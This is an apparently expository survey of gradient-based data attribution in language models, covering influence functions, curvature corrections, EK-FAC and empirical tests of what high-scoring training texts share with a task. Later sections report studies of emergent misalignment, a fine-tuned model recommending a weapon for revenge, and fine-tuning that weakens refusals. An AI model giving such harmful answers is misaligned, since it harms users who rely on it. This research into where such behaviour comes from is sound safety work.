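Suppose a model has two weights, and J has curvature 100 along the first and 1 along the second. The task gradient is (1, 1), text A's gradient is (1, 0.1), and text B's is (0, 1).

| Score | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 1.1 | 1 |
| Cosine | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Influence score | 0.11 | 1 |
| Cosine after rescaling by curvature | 0.77 | 0.995 |

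The influence score for A is 1 × 1/100 + 1 × 0.1/1 = 0.11. Dividing the entries of both gradients by the square roots of the curvatures, here 10 and 1, and then taking an ordinary dot product gives the same number. The last row shows the cosine between the rescaled gradients. It is also higher for B, so the reversal isn't only an effect of gradient length.

Ten elevenths of A's dot product comes from the first weight, which the rest of the training data constrain tightly, so counting A more heavily in training would barely move it. B acts on the second weight, which the data constrain only loosely, so counting B more heavily would have a lasting effect on the task. The two scores disagree because they describe different amounts of training, and the dot product still ranks the two texts correctly for a single small step.

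Curvature has the opposite effect on forgetting. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves out the pretraining texts, so their loss doesn't limit how far the weights move. Moving the first weight by d then raises the average pretraining loss by ½ × 100 × d², a hundred times as much as moving the second weight by d. Fine-tuning can therefore do the most damage in the directions that an influence function discounts, so a low influence score doesn't show that fine-tuning on a task will leave the loss on a text unchanged.

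The correction also matters for finding shared components. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes it as favouring influence specific to a concept over directions that broadly perturb the model. This helps find the source of a particular fact. But if a task reuses an attention head that many pretraining texts depend on, the curvature along that head's weights is probably high, and the correction would reduce the head's contribution to the score.

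### Making the curvature usable

For a model with seven billion weights, the Hessian has about 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store or invert. Inverting it would cause problems even if it fitted in memory, because training stops before the loss reaches a minimum, so the loss curves downwards in some directions and is almost flat in others. Inverting a curvature of 0.001 multiplies the part of the score in that direction by 1,000, and a curvature of −0.001 does the same but also reverses the sign.

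Researchers usually avoid negative curvature by replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix G. A language model computes the probabilities of the next token from output scores called logits. G includes the curvature of the loss as a function of the logits but treats the logits as if they changed linearly with the weights. It is the average of Jᵀ H_y J, where J now holds the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights and H_y is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the logits. The usual training loss never curves downwards as a function of the logits, so G has no negative curvature.

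In language models, G can also be described using gradients on sampled tokens. At each position in a text, we sample the next token from the model's own prediction and compute the gradient as if that token were correct. G's curvature in any direction is the average squared component of these gradients along it. Curvature is therefore high in directions where typical texts produce gradients with large components, whether positive or negative.

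Damping limits the influence of almost flat directions by adding a constant λ to every curvature before inverting. The score becomes g_Fᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ g_P, where I is the identity matrix. This is equivalent to adding a penalty of λ/2 times the squared distance that the weights move. When λ is very large, the original curvatures hardly matter, and the ranking is the same as for the dot product. Damping changes the scores of texts A and B in the example as follows.

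| Damping λ | Score of A divided by score of B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 1.01 |
| 10,000 | 1.09 |

The order reverses at λ = 890, and as λ grows further, the ratio approaches 1.1, the ratio of the dot products. Grosse and colleagues set λ in each layer to a tenth of the average curvature there. In this example, λ would be about 5, and B would stay far ahead.

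### EK-FAC in one layer

Even G is far too large to compute directly, so Grosse and colleagues approximate it with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). EK-FAC treats each layer separately and ignores any curvature that links weights in different layers.

An MLP layer that multiplies 4,096 inputs by a weight matrix to produce 16,384 outputs has 67 million weights, so its part of G has 4.5 × 10¹⁵ entries. For a single token, the derivative for the weight between input j and output i is the value of input j times the derivative of the loss with respect to output i. An older method, K-FAC, assumes that the inputs are statistically independent of the output derivatives, so it needs only a matrix A of average products between inputs, with 17 million entries, and a matrix S of average products between output derivatives, with 268 million. If V is a gradient arranged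 as a matrix, the corrected gradient is S⁻¹ V A⁻¹.

EK-FAC keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but measures the curvature along each one again.

1. Run a sample of texts through the model, draw next tokens from its predictions, and estimate A and S.
2. Compute the eigenvectors of A and S, the directions in which each matrix only stretches. Each pair of eigenvectors, one from A and one from S, defines a direction for the layer's weights, which gives 67 million directions.
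3. Run more texts through the model and record the average squared length of their gradients along each direction. These are the corrected curvatures.
4. To correct a gradient, express it in these directions, divide each entry by its curvature plus λ, and convert the result back.

Step 3 matters when the independence assumption is wrong. Suppose that along one direction, half the tokens have a squared input of 9 and a squared output derivative of 1, and the other half have the reverse. K-FAC multiplies the two averages and gets 5 × 5 = 25, while EK-FAC averages the products and gets 9. In a transformer, the gradient for a text is a sum over its tokens. Step 3 uses the exact sum, so it also captures some of the correlation between tokens.

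The eigenvectors and curvatures for this layer take up 5.25 times as much space as its weights. After computing them, a researcher corrects the task gradient once and takes its dot product with the gradient of each pretraining text, so searching a corpus takes about as much computation as using plain dot products. Grosse and colleagues also compressed the corrected task gradients so that they could hold hundreds in memory and compare each pretraining text with all of them in one pass through the corpus.

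Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, tested the approximation on a small language model with about 1.6 million weights in its MLP and attention layers. They ranked 500 training texts for each of ten test texts. Their reference was conjugate gradient, which solves for the corrected gradient iteratively and must start again for every test text.

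| Method | Rank correlation with reference | Preparation | Time per test text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjugate gradient (reference) | – | none | 15 minutes |
| Gradient dot product | 0.22 | none | 6 seconds |
| EK-FAC, MLP layers only | 0.52 | 1.1 hours | 3 seconds |
| EK-FAC, MLP and attention layers | 0.61 | 1.2 hours | 4 seconds |

The low correlation for the dot product means that curvature changes the ranking a great deal in this model. EK-FAC recovers much, but not all, of that change. The reference is an estimate of the influence score, so the comparison doesn't test whether influence scores predict the effect of removing a text.

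In the same experiment, Bao and colleagues compared MLP and attention weights. Attention had 25% of the weights they analysed but only 14.5% of the total influence, so an MLP weight had about twice as much influence as an attention weight. They suggest that analysing only the MLP layers is a reasonable way to save computation in large models. Grosse and colleagues had already done this, but noted that it probably misses some patterns of influence. Leaving out attention is risky for anyone studying reuse, because induction heads are attention heads and the 14.5% comes from a tiny model that had not been fine-tuned. One can also restrict the score to a single attention head.

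### From a fine-tuned prediction back to pretraining

The influence score above uses one set of weights and one training set, but fine-tuning adds a second of each. One can compute the whole score at the fine-tuned weights if fine-tuning kept the original output layer. But if fine-tuning replaced that layer, for example with a binary classifier, the model can no longer predict the next token, so the pretraining loss is undefined.

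Chen, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Stage Influence Function*, began with the simpler case of a frozen encoder. Fine-tuning leaves the pretrained layers, with weights W, unchanged and trains only new layers, with weights Θ, on top of them. Extra weight on a pretraining example then affects a test prediction by two routes. It shifts W, which changes the prediction directly, and the shift in W also changes which Θ fits the fine-tuning data best. Adding the two effects gives

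change in test loss = (g_W − H_WΘ H_ΘΘ⁻¹ g_Θ)ᵀ × (shift in W)

Here g_W and g_Θ are the gradients of the test loss. H_ΘΘ is the curvature of the fine-tuning loss along the new weights, and H_WΘ contains the mixed second derivatives with respect to the old and new weights. The ordinary influence function for pretraining gives the shift in W, so the complete formula contains two inverse curvatures.

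To check the scores, Chen, Si and colleagues removed individual pretraining images, repeated both stages of training, and measured how much the fine-tuning task's test loss changed. They pretrained one small image classifier to tell birds from frogs and fine-tuned it on eight other kinds of object. They pretrained another on four of the ten digits and fine-tuned it on the other six. The scores correlated with the measured changes at 0.62 for the objects and 0.47 for the digits. Replacing every inverse Hessian with the identity matrix reduced the correlation for digits to 0.17, which is fairly direct evidence that curvature adds information. They also applied the method to a language model with 93.6 million weights, again frozen, but only gave examples of high- and low-scoring sentences.

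Full fine-tuning is harder because it changes the pretrained weights themselves. If the fine-tuning loss had a single minimum and training reached it, the starting point would make no difference, and no pretraining text would have any influence at all. In practice the starting point matters a lot. Chen, Si and colleagues therefore assume that the fine-tuned weights stay close to the pretrained ones, and Bao and colleagues adopt the same assumption for language models. They treat fine-tuning as if it minimised

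L_ft(θ) + (α/2) ‖θ − θ_pt‖²

where L_ft is the fine-tuning loss, θ_pt stands for the pretrained weights and α sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from them. At the minimum, the gradient of L_ft plus α(θ_ft − θ_pt) is zero. A small shift in θ_pt therefore shifts the fine-tuned weights θ_ft by α(H_ft + αI)⁻¹ times as much. Since extra weight on a pretraining text shifts θ_pt by −H_pt⁻¹ g_P, its effect on the loss of the fine-tuned model is

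−α g_Fᵀ (H_ft + αI)⁻¹ H_pt⁻¹ g_P

The task gradient g_F is measured at the fine-tuned weights and g_P at the pretrained weights. H_ft and H_pt are the Hessians of the fine-tuning and pretraining losses. Bao and colleagues drop the factor −α, so a higher score means the text helps more. They approximate both Hessians with damped EK-FAC.

The factor α(H_ft + αI)⁻¹ determines how much of a pretraining text's effect remains after fine-tuning. In a direction where the fine-tuning loss has curvature h, the remaining fraction is α/(h + α). With α = 0.1, half the effect remains where h is 0.1, but only 1% where h is 10. On this model, pretraining has the most influence on whatever the fine-tuning data leave undetermined. An experiment by Chen, Si and colleagues is consistent with this, since tripling both the number of fine-tuning examples and the number of training steps reduced the average size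 of the scores from 0.22 to 0.15.

They also found that scores depend on how related the tasks are. With a frozen encoder trained on birds and frogs, the average score was 0.055 for fine-tuning on the same task and 0.025 for fine-tuning to tell cars from deer. But when fine-tuning changed the encoder, the correlation between the scores and the measured effect of removing images was only 0.40 for the object classifier.

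Bao and colleagues checked the assumption of closeness on two pairs of language models. In both, fine-tuning had moved the weights by at most 8% of their original length. At the strength they used, the penalty would have added 0.018 to a fine-tuning loss of 1.61 in one pair and 0.005 to a loss of 0.82 in the other. These figures make the assumption plausible but don't establish it. Fine-tuned weights may be close to the pretrained ones because training stopped early, in which case they are not at a minimum of the penalised loss.

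Bao and colleagues tested the method mainly on fact tracing, which means finding the sentences that state the answer to a question, such as where a person was born. They used BLOOMZ-560m, a fine-tuned version of the language model BLOOM-560m. For each question, they ranked candidates that included the correct sentences, 100 sentences with similar wording, 100 with the same answer and 100 chosen at random. With damping of 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻⁶, the two-stage score ranked the correct sentences higher than word overlap, similarity of internal representations, the gradient dot product or a one-stage influence score did. With damping of 10⁻⁴, it lost most of its advantage over the dot product and the one-stage score.

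Even the best results were far from perfect. This may be partly because the model never learned some of the facts, in which case there may be no source to find. The right answer was among its top three for only 46% of the questions. In fact tracing, a score also gets credit for finding sentences that state the fact, whether or not removing them would change the model, so researchers have also run controlled tests, such as *Under the Influence* (2026).

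A larger model, dolly-v2-3b, wrongly answered China when asked where fortune cookies come from. The Wikipedia article with the highest influence on that answer said that the cookies are not a Chinese tradition and described a similar cookie from nineteenth-century Kyoto. The article is on topic, but it contradicts the answer it supposedly supports. Its relevance is also weak evidence for the method, because Bao and colleagues used a text-embedding model to select similar articles before computing any influence.

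### Objections to influence functions

The derivation assumes that training has reached a single lowest point of the loss, which is rarely true of neural networks. Barez and colleagues report that the original form of the influence function performs poorly in practice. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, investigated why by removing training examples one at a time and comparing the influence function's predictions with three outcomes. The table gives the correlations for networks that classify handwritten digits.

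| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the final weights | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer MLP | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The proximal Bregman response is the result of training further from the final weights on a different objective. This objective changes how much one example's loss counts, and it penalises changes in the network's outputs on the training data and movement away from the final weights. Before the example's loss is reweighted, the final weights already minimise this objective, even if the original training never converged. The derivation therefore doesn't require convergence, and it leads to the damped Gauss-Newton formula, −(G + λI)⁻¹ g_P.

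Bae and colleagues traced the mismatch between influence functions and retraining mainly to three causes: retraining from scratch can end at a different minimum, damping keeps the weights close to where they were, and the original network hadn't finished training. Errors from the linear approximation and from inverting the curvature matrix were much smaller. They conclude that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity from the one people had assumed.

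Grosse and colleagues used the same response as their standard for a language model with 810 million weights. EK-FAC matched it better than the gradient dot product did, and the dot product's top-ranked texts had no noticeable connection to the prompt. But the comparison somewhat favours EK-FAC because the standard uses the same curvature and damping.

Removing one text and retraining is also a very noisy way to test a score, because a single text among hundreds of millions changes the model only slightly, and shuffling the order of the training data can change it more. In the 52-billion-weight model, Grosse and colleagues rarely found a score above 0.1, so a second copy of a text would usually change the log-probability of a whole answer by less than 0.1. If the network hasn't converged, retraining from its final weights also improves its fit to the other examples, which can hide the effect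 of the missing one. The test itself may therefore account for some of a score's poor correlation with one retraining run.

The objection to damping is harder to dismiss. Bae and colleagues found that raising λ made the approximations more accurate but widened the gap between the damped objective and ordinary retraining, so no setting is neutral. Damping reversed the order of texts A and B in the two-weight example and removed most of the two-stage score's advantage in fact tracing. Anyone reporting an influence score should state the λ they used, because it limits how far the weights may move.

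### Influence as the effect of further training

Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, propose a way to answer these objections. Someone who has only the finished model cannot find out how much each text contributed to it, but can measure how sensitive it is to each text by training it further with and without that text. Wei and colleagues subtract the change that further training would cause anyway and average over many random orderings of the data.

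Gradient scores approximate the effect of leaving a text out of training. If we treat the loss as linear around the final weights, the estimated effect is proportional to the gradient dot product. Including curvature gives the influence function. Neither derivation needs the model to be at a minimum, but when it isn't, the exact influence formula replaces g_P with g_P + H_P Δ. Here H_P is the Hessian of the loss on P, and Δ is the change in the weights that further training on all the data would produce. Existing methods leave out the H_P Δ term.

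The example with texts A and B shows how the two scores are related. Suppose training continues from the minimum on the whole dataset, with a step size of 0.001 and a small extra weight ε on one text. The table shows the resulting drop in task loss, divided by ε.

| Steps of further training | Extra weight on A | Extra weight on B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00110 | 0.00100 |
| 3 | 0.00301 | 0.00300 |
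| 4 | 0.00384 | 0.00399 |
| 10 | 0.00751 | 0.00996 |
| 1,000 | 0.073 | 0.632 |
| No limit | 0.11 | 1 |

Text A helps more for the first three steps, as the dot product predicts, but B helps more from the fourth step onwards. Stopping early has a similar effect to strong damping, since both limit how far the weights can move in flat directions. Choosing λ can therefore be interpreted as roughly choosing how much further training to consider.

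Wei and colleagues tested eight gradient-based methods on small networks for tabular data, an image classifier and a BERT model fine-tuned to judge the sentiment of sentences. They left out 50 or 100 training examples in turn and averaged over 100 random orderings. The dot product generally matched the effects of further training better than the cosine did, as the Taylor expansion suggests. The dot product was among the best methods at first but became less accurate as training went on. Influence functions were steadier but never matched the dot product at its best. All the methods were much less accurate for images and sentences than for tabular data.

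Averaging over more orderings improved the match in every case, and most of the gain came from the first 10 or 20 orderings. This supports the complaint that a single removal is a noisy target. The experiments also give some reason to prefer the plain dot product for predicting the effects of a short fine-tuning run. They aren't conclusive, because Wei and colleagues continued training on the original data, whereas fine-tuning usually switches to new data, and none of their experiments traced a model's behaviour to pretraining texts.

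Influence scores measure sensitivity to small changes around the final weights, which also limits what they can show about a component's origins. As with ORCA, a text that mattered early in pretraining may have little further effect on the finished model. Grosse and colleagues therefore expect influence functions to miss the formation of complex circuits.

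## What do high-scoring pretraining texts share with the task?

A gradient score ranks pretraining texts but doesn't explain the ranking. A text near the top might state a fact needed for the task, demonstrate the same method, use the same grammatical construction or just contain the same words. Researchers often read the top texts to see what they share with the task, but a text can look relevant without having taught the model anything. A stricter test is whether the score ranks training data highly when researchers already know that data to be the source of an ability.

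### Finding the source of a known ability

*Under the Influence* reports a test of this kind on small models of the GPT-2 type.

1. Split the training corpus into sentences that have some property, such as a grammatical construction, and sentences that lack it.
2. Train one model on the whole corpus and another, from the same initial weights, only on the sentences that lack the property.
3. Show both models pairs of sentences that differ only in the property, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". Keep the pairs where the full model gives the correct sentence the higher probability and the filtered model doesn't.
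4. For each of these pairs, score about five million training sentences and count how many of the top ten have the property.

The researchers chose four constructions: reflexive pronouns like "himself"; "there" with quantifiers ("There are few cars", but not "There are all cars"); wh-islands, which restrict how English forms questions; and negative polarity items, words such as "anymore" that normally need a negation nearby.

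The largest model had 356 million weights and trained on 5.6 billion tokens. Removing the relevant sentences lowered its accuracy from 75% to 50% on reflexives, from 86% to 54% on polarity items and from 59% to 45% on wh-islands. Guessing gives 50%. On "there" it fell only from 98% to 91%, possibly because the filter missed some sentences. The model therefore learned most of what it knew about the first three constructions from the removed data. But each condition had only one training run, so the model's answers on some individual pairs probably switched between right and wrong by chance.

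The researchers ranked each training sentence by its score for the correct test sentence minus its score for the incorrect one. The subtraction removes most of what the two test sentences have in common, so the difference should depend mainly on the property. They compared three scores, all cosines between compressed gradients. The plain cosine does not account for curvature. TrackStar rescales the gradients by how they vary across training and test sentences, and K-FAC, the simpler relative of EK-FAC, uses an estimate of the curvature. The table gives the share of top-ten sentences that had the property.

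| Construction | Test pairs | Plain cosine | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with quantifiers | 69 | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Negative polarity items | 33 | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Wh-islands | 191 | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Reflexives | 354 | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

The researchers call the plain cosine consistently the weakest of the three methods, but on wh-islands it found more than twice as many relevant sentences as TrackStar. The percentages also depend on the definition of a correct choice. Comparing the average log-probability per token instead of the total leaves 222 reflexive pairs and raises K-FAC's precision on them to 46.2%, but doesn't change the ranking of the methods.

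Facts were harder to trace. The researchers tested relations between two entities, such as a country and its capital, and counted a fact as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first in three different phrasings. They used the 5.6-billion-token model and another trained on Wikipedia. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy only from 18.8% to 15.1% in the first model and from 20.5% to 17.3% in the second. This left 52 and 261 facts that they could trace to the removed data. At best, 35% and 26% of the top ten sentences mentioned both entities.

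Many of the misses were still related to the test sentence. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but it connects "boy" with a masculine pronoun, which could help a model prefer "himself". Most of K-FAC's misses had a partial cue like this. However, the researchers listed the cues after looking at the top sentences, and words like "his" and "not" are common in any text, so some of the matches may be coincidences. A parallel study by Dai and colleagues, which *Under the Influence* cites, provides better evidence. Across 15 constructions, they removed the most influential sentences that did not contain the construction, and accuracy fell further than when they removed the same number at random.

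### Shared words

High-scoring texts seem to share more than words with the task. *Under the Influence* compared gradient scores with BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. BM25 recovered reflexives perfectly and equalled the best gradient score on wh-islands, but it did worse on everything else.

The two test sentences for reflexives differ in a single word, which helps explain the result, since searching for the difference means searching for "himself". K-FAC's 30% shows that gradient scores do not simply reflect word overlap, though ranking by overlap would have worked better here. For facts, the comparison puts BM25 at a disadvantage. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so BM25 gives a text no credit for also mentioning Paris. BM25 did substantially better when the researchers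 ranked sentences by the correct statement alone.

The gradient scores still depend heavily on exact words. Top-ranked sentences that contained the right construction usually had it in the same form as the test sentence. For polarity items, about 30% of such sentences used a different item, for example "anymore" where the test sentence had "at all". The share with a different form was 11.3% for "there" and below 3% on average for wh-islands and reflexives.

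In the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top sentences for a fact mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19% mentioned both. Some had the right relation but the wrong answer, such as a sentence about the capital of Germany for a question about France. These texts could be real influences, because single mentions are far more common than joint ones and the model's answers may depend partly on which answers are likely in general.

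About 22% of the top sentences were fragments without a finite verb, like "Buenos Aires, October 23." Most of these were already counted above because they mention a correct entity. The researchers attribute the fragments' high scores to the scaling of every gradient to length 1. The cosine favoured long texts in the earlier noise calculation, but that calculation assumed that every token pushes the gradient in the relevant direction. In a long sentence about something else, only the city's name does, and the other tokens dilute its effect. In a fragment, the name supplies most of the gradient. So whether the cosine favours long or short texts depends on how the relevant material is spread through them.

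### Closeness in meaning

In *GradientSpace*, Sridharan, Ravikumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether sentences with similar meanings also have similar gradients. They took 500 pairs of sentences from a benchmark in which people had rated how similar their meanings were. For each pair, they computed the cosine between the text embeddings, which are vectors that represent meaning, and the cosine between the gradients of LoRA matrices in Llama 2 7B. The two cosines correlated poorly. This may be partly because the gradient of a single sentence is noisy, which would weaken any correlation. But Han and colleagues' search, which used much longer texts, didn't favour texts on the same subject either.

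Sridharan and colleagues then used gradients to sort a mixture of finance questions, children's stories, programming exercises and mathematics problems into seven groups. Some groups matched a single source, such as one whose typical words were "stock", "tax" and "loan" and another whose typical words were "happy", "little" and "girl". Others mixed sources, including one whose typical words were "function", "return", "price" and "calculate". They conclude that gradients group texts by what the model has to do rather than by topic. The word lists aren't enough to show this, because texts that require calculation also look alike on the page.

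Grouping by gradient produced better models. With a separate LoRA adapter trained on each group, Llama 2 reached 59.1% accuracy on the mixed data, compared with 53.3% when the groups were based on embeddings. On a set of harder mathematics problems, the figures were 46.8% and 32.9%. The two methods also differed in how they formed the groups and how many they used, so the gain may not come entirely from the gradients.

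Another of their results complicates the claim that meaning and gradients are unrelated. To use the separate adapters, a system must decide which group a new prompt belongs to. Choosing the group with the closest average text embedding was 95.1% accurate, and choosing by gradient was 96.4% accurate. Embeddings therefore seem to predict fairly well which broad kind of text an example's gradient resembles, even if they are poor predictors of whether two particular sentences will have similar gradients.

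### Procedures and answers

For a reasoning question, the most relevant text might be one that shows how to solve the problem, even if it never mentions the answer. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) looked for such texts with EK-FAC influence scores. They used two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, and five million pretraining texts of 512 tokens each. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical questions. The mathematical questions involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line or simple equations.

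The scores compare a fine-tuned model's behaviour with pretraining data. They use the gradients of the answers at the fine-tuned weights and the gradients of the pretraining texts at the pretrained weights, and leave out the curvature of the fine-tuning loss.

In the 7-billion-weight model, at least one of the 500 highest-scoring texts contained the answer for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. In the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. The larger model's factual questions were more obscure, which probably explains its lower figure on them. Ruis and colleagues also searched a random part of the corpus and found intermediate steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions in texts outside the top 500, so the mathematical answers weren't missing from the top 500 simply because the corpus lacked them.

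The high-scoring texts for mathematics often contained a method. For slope questions, texts that gave the formula or implemented it in code appeared in the top 100 for 16 of 20 questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. Only 20 different texts account for all these appearances. A text that scored highly for one slope question tended to score highly for the others, even though the questions used different numbers. For most pairs of factual questions, the scores were uncorrelated.

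Relative to the amount of information in the answer, single texts also influenced mathematical answers less than factual ones, and their influence varied less from question to question. Ruis and colleagues infer that the models reason by combining procedures from many texts, while their factual answers depend on a smaller number of specific texts.

The slope questions are worded alike, and so are the model's answers to them, which could explain the correlation. Ruis and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning, and the correlation mostly disappeared. They attribute some of the original correlation to the layout of the reasoning steps, but most of it to the procedure.

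Another objection, which is harder to rule out, is that the models might depend on rare texts that Ruis and colleagues missed because they searched only a sample of the pretraining data. They consider this unlikely for arithmetic with small numbers, and it would not explain why texts with the slope formula scored so highly. Their scores also leave out the attention layers, where some forms of reasoning may take place.

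Code was overrepresented among the texts with the highest scores for mathematics. Programming questions and answers from Stack Exchange, for example, were about ten times as common among them as in the whole corpus. But code was similarly overrepresented among the texts with the most negative scores. A text's type therefore seems to affect the size of its score, but whether the text helps or harms depends on something more specific.

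### Narrowing the target

The gradient of a whole answer reflects everything the model needs to predict its words, including topic, style and incidental details. For example, in *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on data containing extreme opinions. When asked about revenge, the model recommended buying a weapon and mentioned identity checks, privacy and speech laws in passing. Ordinary influence scores traced this answer to training data about legal terms, tax relief and food. Kowal and colleagues call such matches syntactic, but most concern incidental subject matter, not grammar.

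Their alternative first finds a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to a trait, such as malice. It then replaces the gradient of the answer's loss with the gradient of the activation along that direction, and leaves the rest of the influence formula unchanged. For the revenge question, data about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime scored high with this method.

A single example is weak evidence, so Kowal and colleagues also removed high-scoring data and retrained. They used four fine-tuning datasets, each half harmless and half harmful (bad medical advice or insecure code, for example). Removing the data that scored highest for the trait reduced malicious answers more with the concept-based score than with ordinary influence. On real conversations between people and assistants, the concept-based score did slightly worse than ordinary influence when they kept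 only a very small share of the data, and better when they kept more than 10%. A much faster method that uses activations instead of gradients did better than both.

*Under the Influence* narrows the target in another way, by subtracting the score for an incorrect sentence. This subtraction was essential for reflexives and polarity items, but ranking by the correct sentence alone gave similar results for "there", wh-islands and facts. Someone comparing a fine-tuning task with pretraining data usually has only correct answers, so the task gradient may mix the skill of interest with the format and vocabulary of the answers.

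### Properties that readers can't see

Some features that raise a score may not be visible in the text. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of harmful data starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 5,900 examples of bad advice about careers, cars or education, and investigated which examples caused harmful answers to unrelated questions.

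They sampled ten answers to each of 44 test questions from the fine-tuned model and had another model grade them. They weighted each answer's gradient by how far its grade was above or below the average for that question. This largely cancelled out whatever the good and bad answers had in common, such as being in English. To check the scores, they removed a fifth of the training examples and fine-tuned again, with 12 runs per condition.

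| Career advice removed | Share of harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None, or a random 20% | about 45% |
| 20% with the highest influence | about 40% |
| 20% with the lowest influence | almost 55% |

The plain gradient cosine did nearly as well as EK-FAC here. The score also separated examples in the middle of the ranking, though not perfectly. When Paulo and colleagues trained on one tenth of the data at a time, the share of harmful answers was about 20 percentage points higher with the highest-scoring tenth than with random examples, and about 20 points lower with the lowest-scoring tenth.

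They then looked for a property that would explain the ranking. Neither an example's length nor its loss predicted its effect well. Scores from a classifier trained to detect harmful text partly matched the ranking, but removing the examples it rated most harmful hardly changed the result. When they had a model grade the examples on several qualities, high-influence advice tended to be more clearly wrong and more overconfident. Both correlations were only moderate, and selecting data by these grades had less effect than selecting it by influence.

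Part of the answer may be that some examples teach the narrow task better. Training on the least influential 20% also lowered the model's rate of bad career advice from about 95% to just under 80%.

The ranking also depended on the model. For advice about cars, the scores from most pairs of models had a rank correlation between 0.3 and 0.6, and for the other two topics some correlations were negative. Scores from two fine-tuning runs of the same model correlated much more strongly, at 0.75 to 0.85. Removing data from OLMo's training set generally had a smaller effect when the data was chosen using another model's scores instead of OLMo's own. A high score therefore depends on what the model has already learned as well as on the text, so it is risky to explain a score just by reading the texts.

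### Changing the weight of a text or changing its content

The bad-advice scores correctly predicted what removing data would do. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* that such predictions often fail on broader data. They studied abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. Using 300 examples of abstention as the target, they computed EK-FAC scores for general fine-tuning data in four models and selected the highest- or lowest-scoring 2.5% of examples.

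If the scores were right, doubling the weight of the highest-scoring examples or deleting the lowest-scoring ones should make a model abstain more. Both changes had unstable effects. Neither reliably increased abstention compared with the original training, and in some cases the model abstained less. Other weights did not help.

Luo and colleagues then kept the same questions but replaced each answer with a statement saying that the model could not answer. The table shows how often each model abstained on unanswerable questions after training.

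| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Highest-scoring rewritten | Lowest-scoring rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Rewriting worked at both ends of the ranking, and in three of the four models it worked better at the low end. This is because high-scoring and low-scoring questions can both concern the limits of what a model can know, while their original answers train a model to behave in opposite ways. One high-scoring question asked for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the original answer declined to give one. A low-scoring question asked whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and the original answer confidently compared them. When Luo and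 colleagues recomputed the scores with the rewritten answers, the negative scores became positive.

A large score, positive or negative, is fairly good evidence that an example is related to the behaviour, but much weaker evidence that training more on the unchanged example would strengthen the behaviour. The same pattern appeared for refusals of harmful requests. On one safety test, doubling the weight of the highest-scoring examples lowered the model's safety score from 0.841 to 0.816, and doubling the weight of the lowest-scoring ones raised it to 0.863, the reverse of the prediction. Rewriting the highest-scoring examples to encourage compliance lowered the safety score to 0.416, compared with 0.631 when random examples were rewritten.

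Differences in the data may explain the conflict with the bad-advice study. Paulo and colleagues removed a fifth of a narrow dataset in which every example pushed the model towards harmful answers, so their scores only had to rank examples by the strength of similar effects. Luo and colleagues changed 2.5% of a varied dataset, where the effect of reweighting is small and hard to distinguish from other differences between training runs.

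The rewriting experiment is more discouraging for the plain gradient cosine. In OLMo2-1B, Luo and colleagues also chose examples by gradient cosine, dot product and several other measures, then rewrote them in the same way. Most of these measures gave results much closer to random selection than to EK-FAC. The cosine had almost matched EK-FAC on the bad advice, so it may be good enough for ranking examples of one kind but poor at picking out the few relevant examples in a mixed collection, which is closer to what searching a pretraining corpus requires.

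## Does the score predict what fine-tuning improves or damages?

Du and colleagues proposed gradient cosine to tell when an auxiliary task was helping a network learn a main task, a narrower purpose than predicting the outcome of fine-tuning. At every step, they computed the gradients of both tasks with respect to their shared weights. They followed the sum of the two gradients if the cosine between them was zero or positive, and ignored the auxiliary task if it was negative. They proved that, with small enough steps, this rule still leads to a local minimum of the main loss, though it may take longer than training on the main task alone.

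In one experiment, each task was to recognise one class of photograph. The gradient cosine was higher for closely related classes, such as trimarans and catamarans, and mostly negative for unrelated ones, such as traffic lights and rock pythons. Training on two unrelated classes together reduced accuracy on the main one. The rule eventually restored accuracy to the level reached by training on the main class alone, but it began to block the auxiliary task only at around step 15,000, possibly because cosine estimates are noisy. In a simulated grid where an agent could learn from a perfect teacher, the auxiliary signal was always useful, and noise made the rule do worse than simply adding the two gradients.

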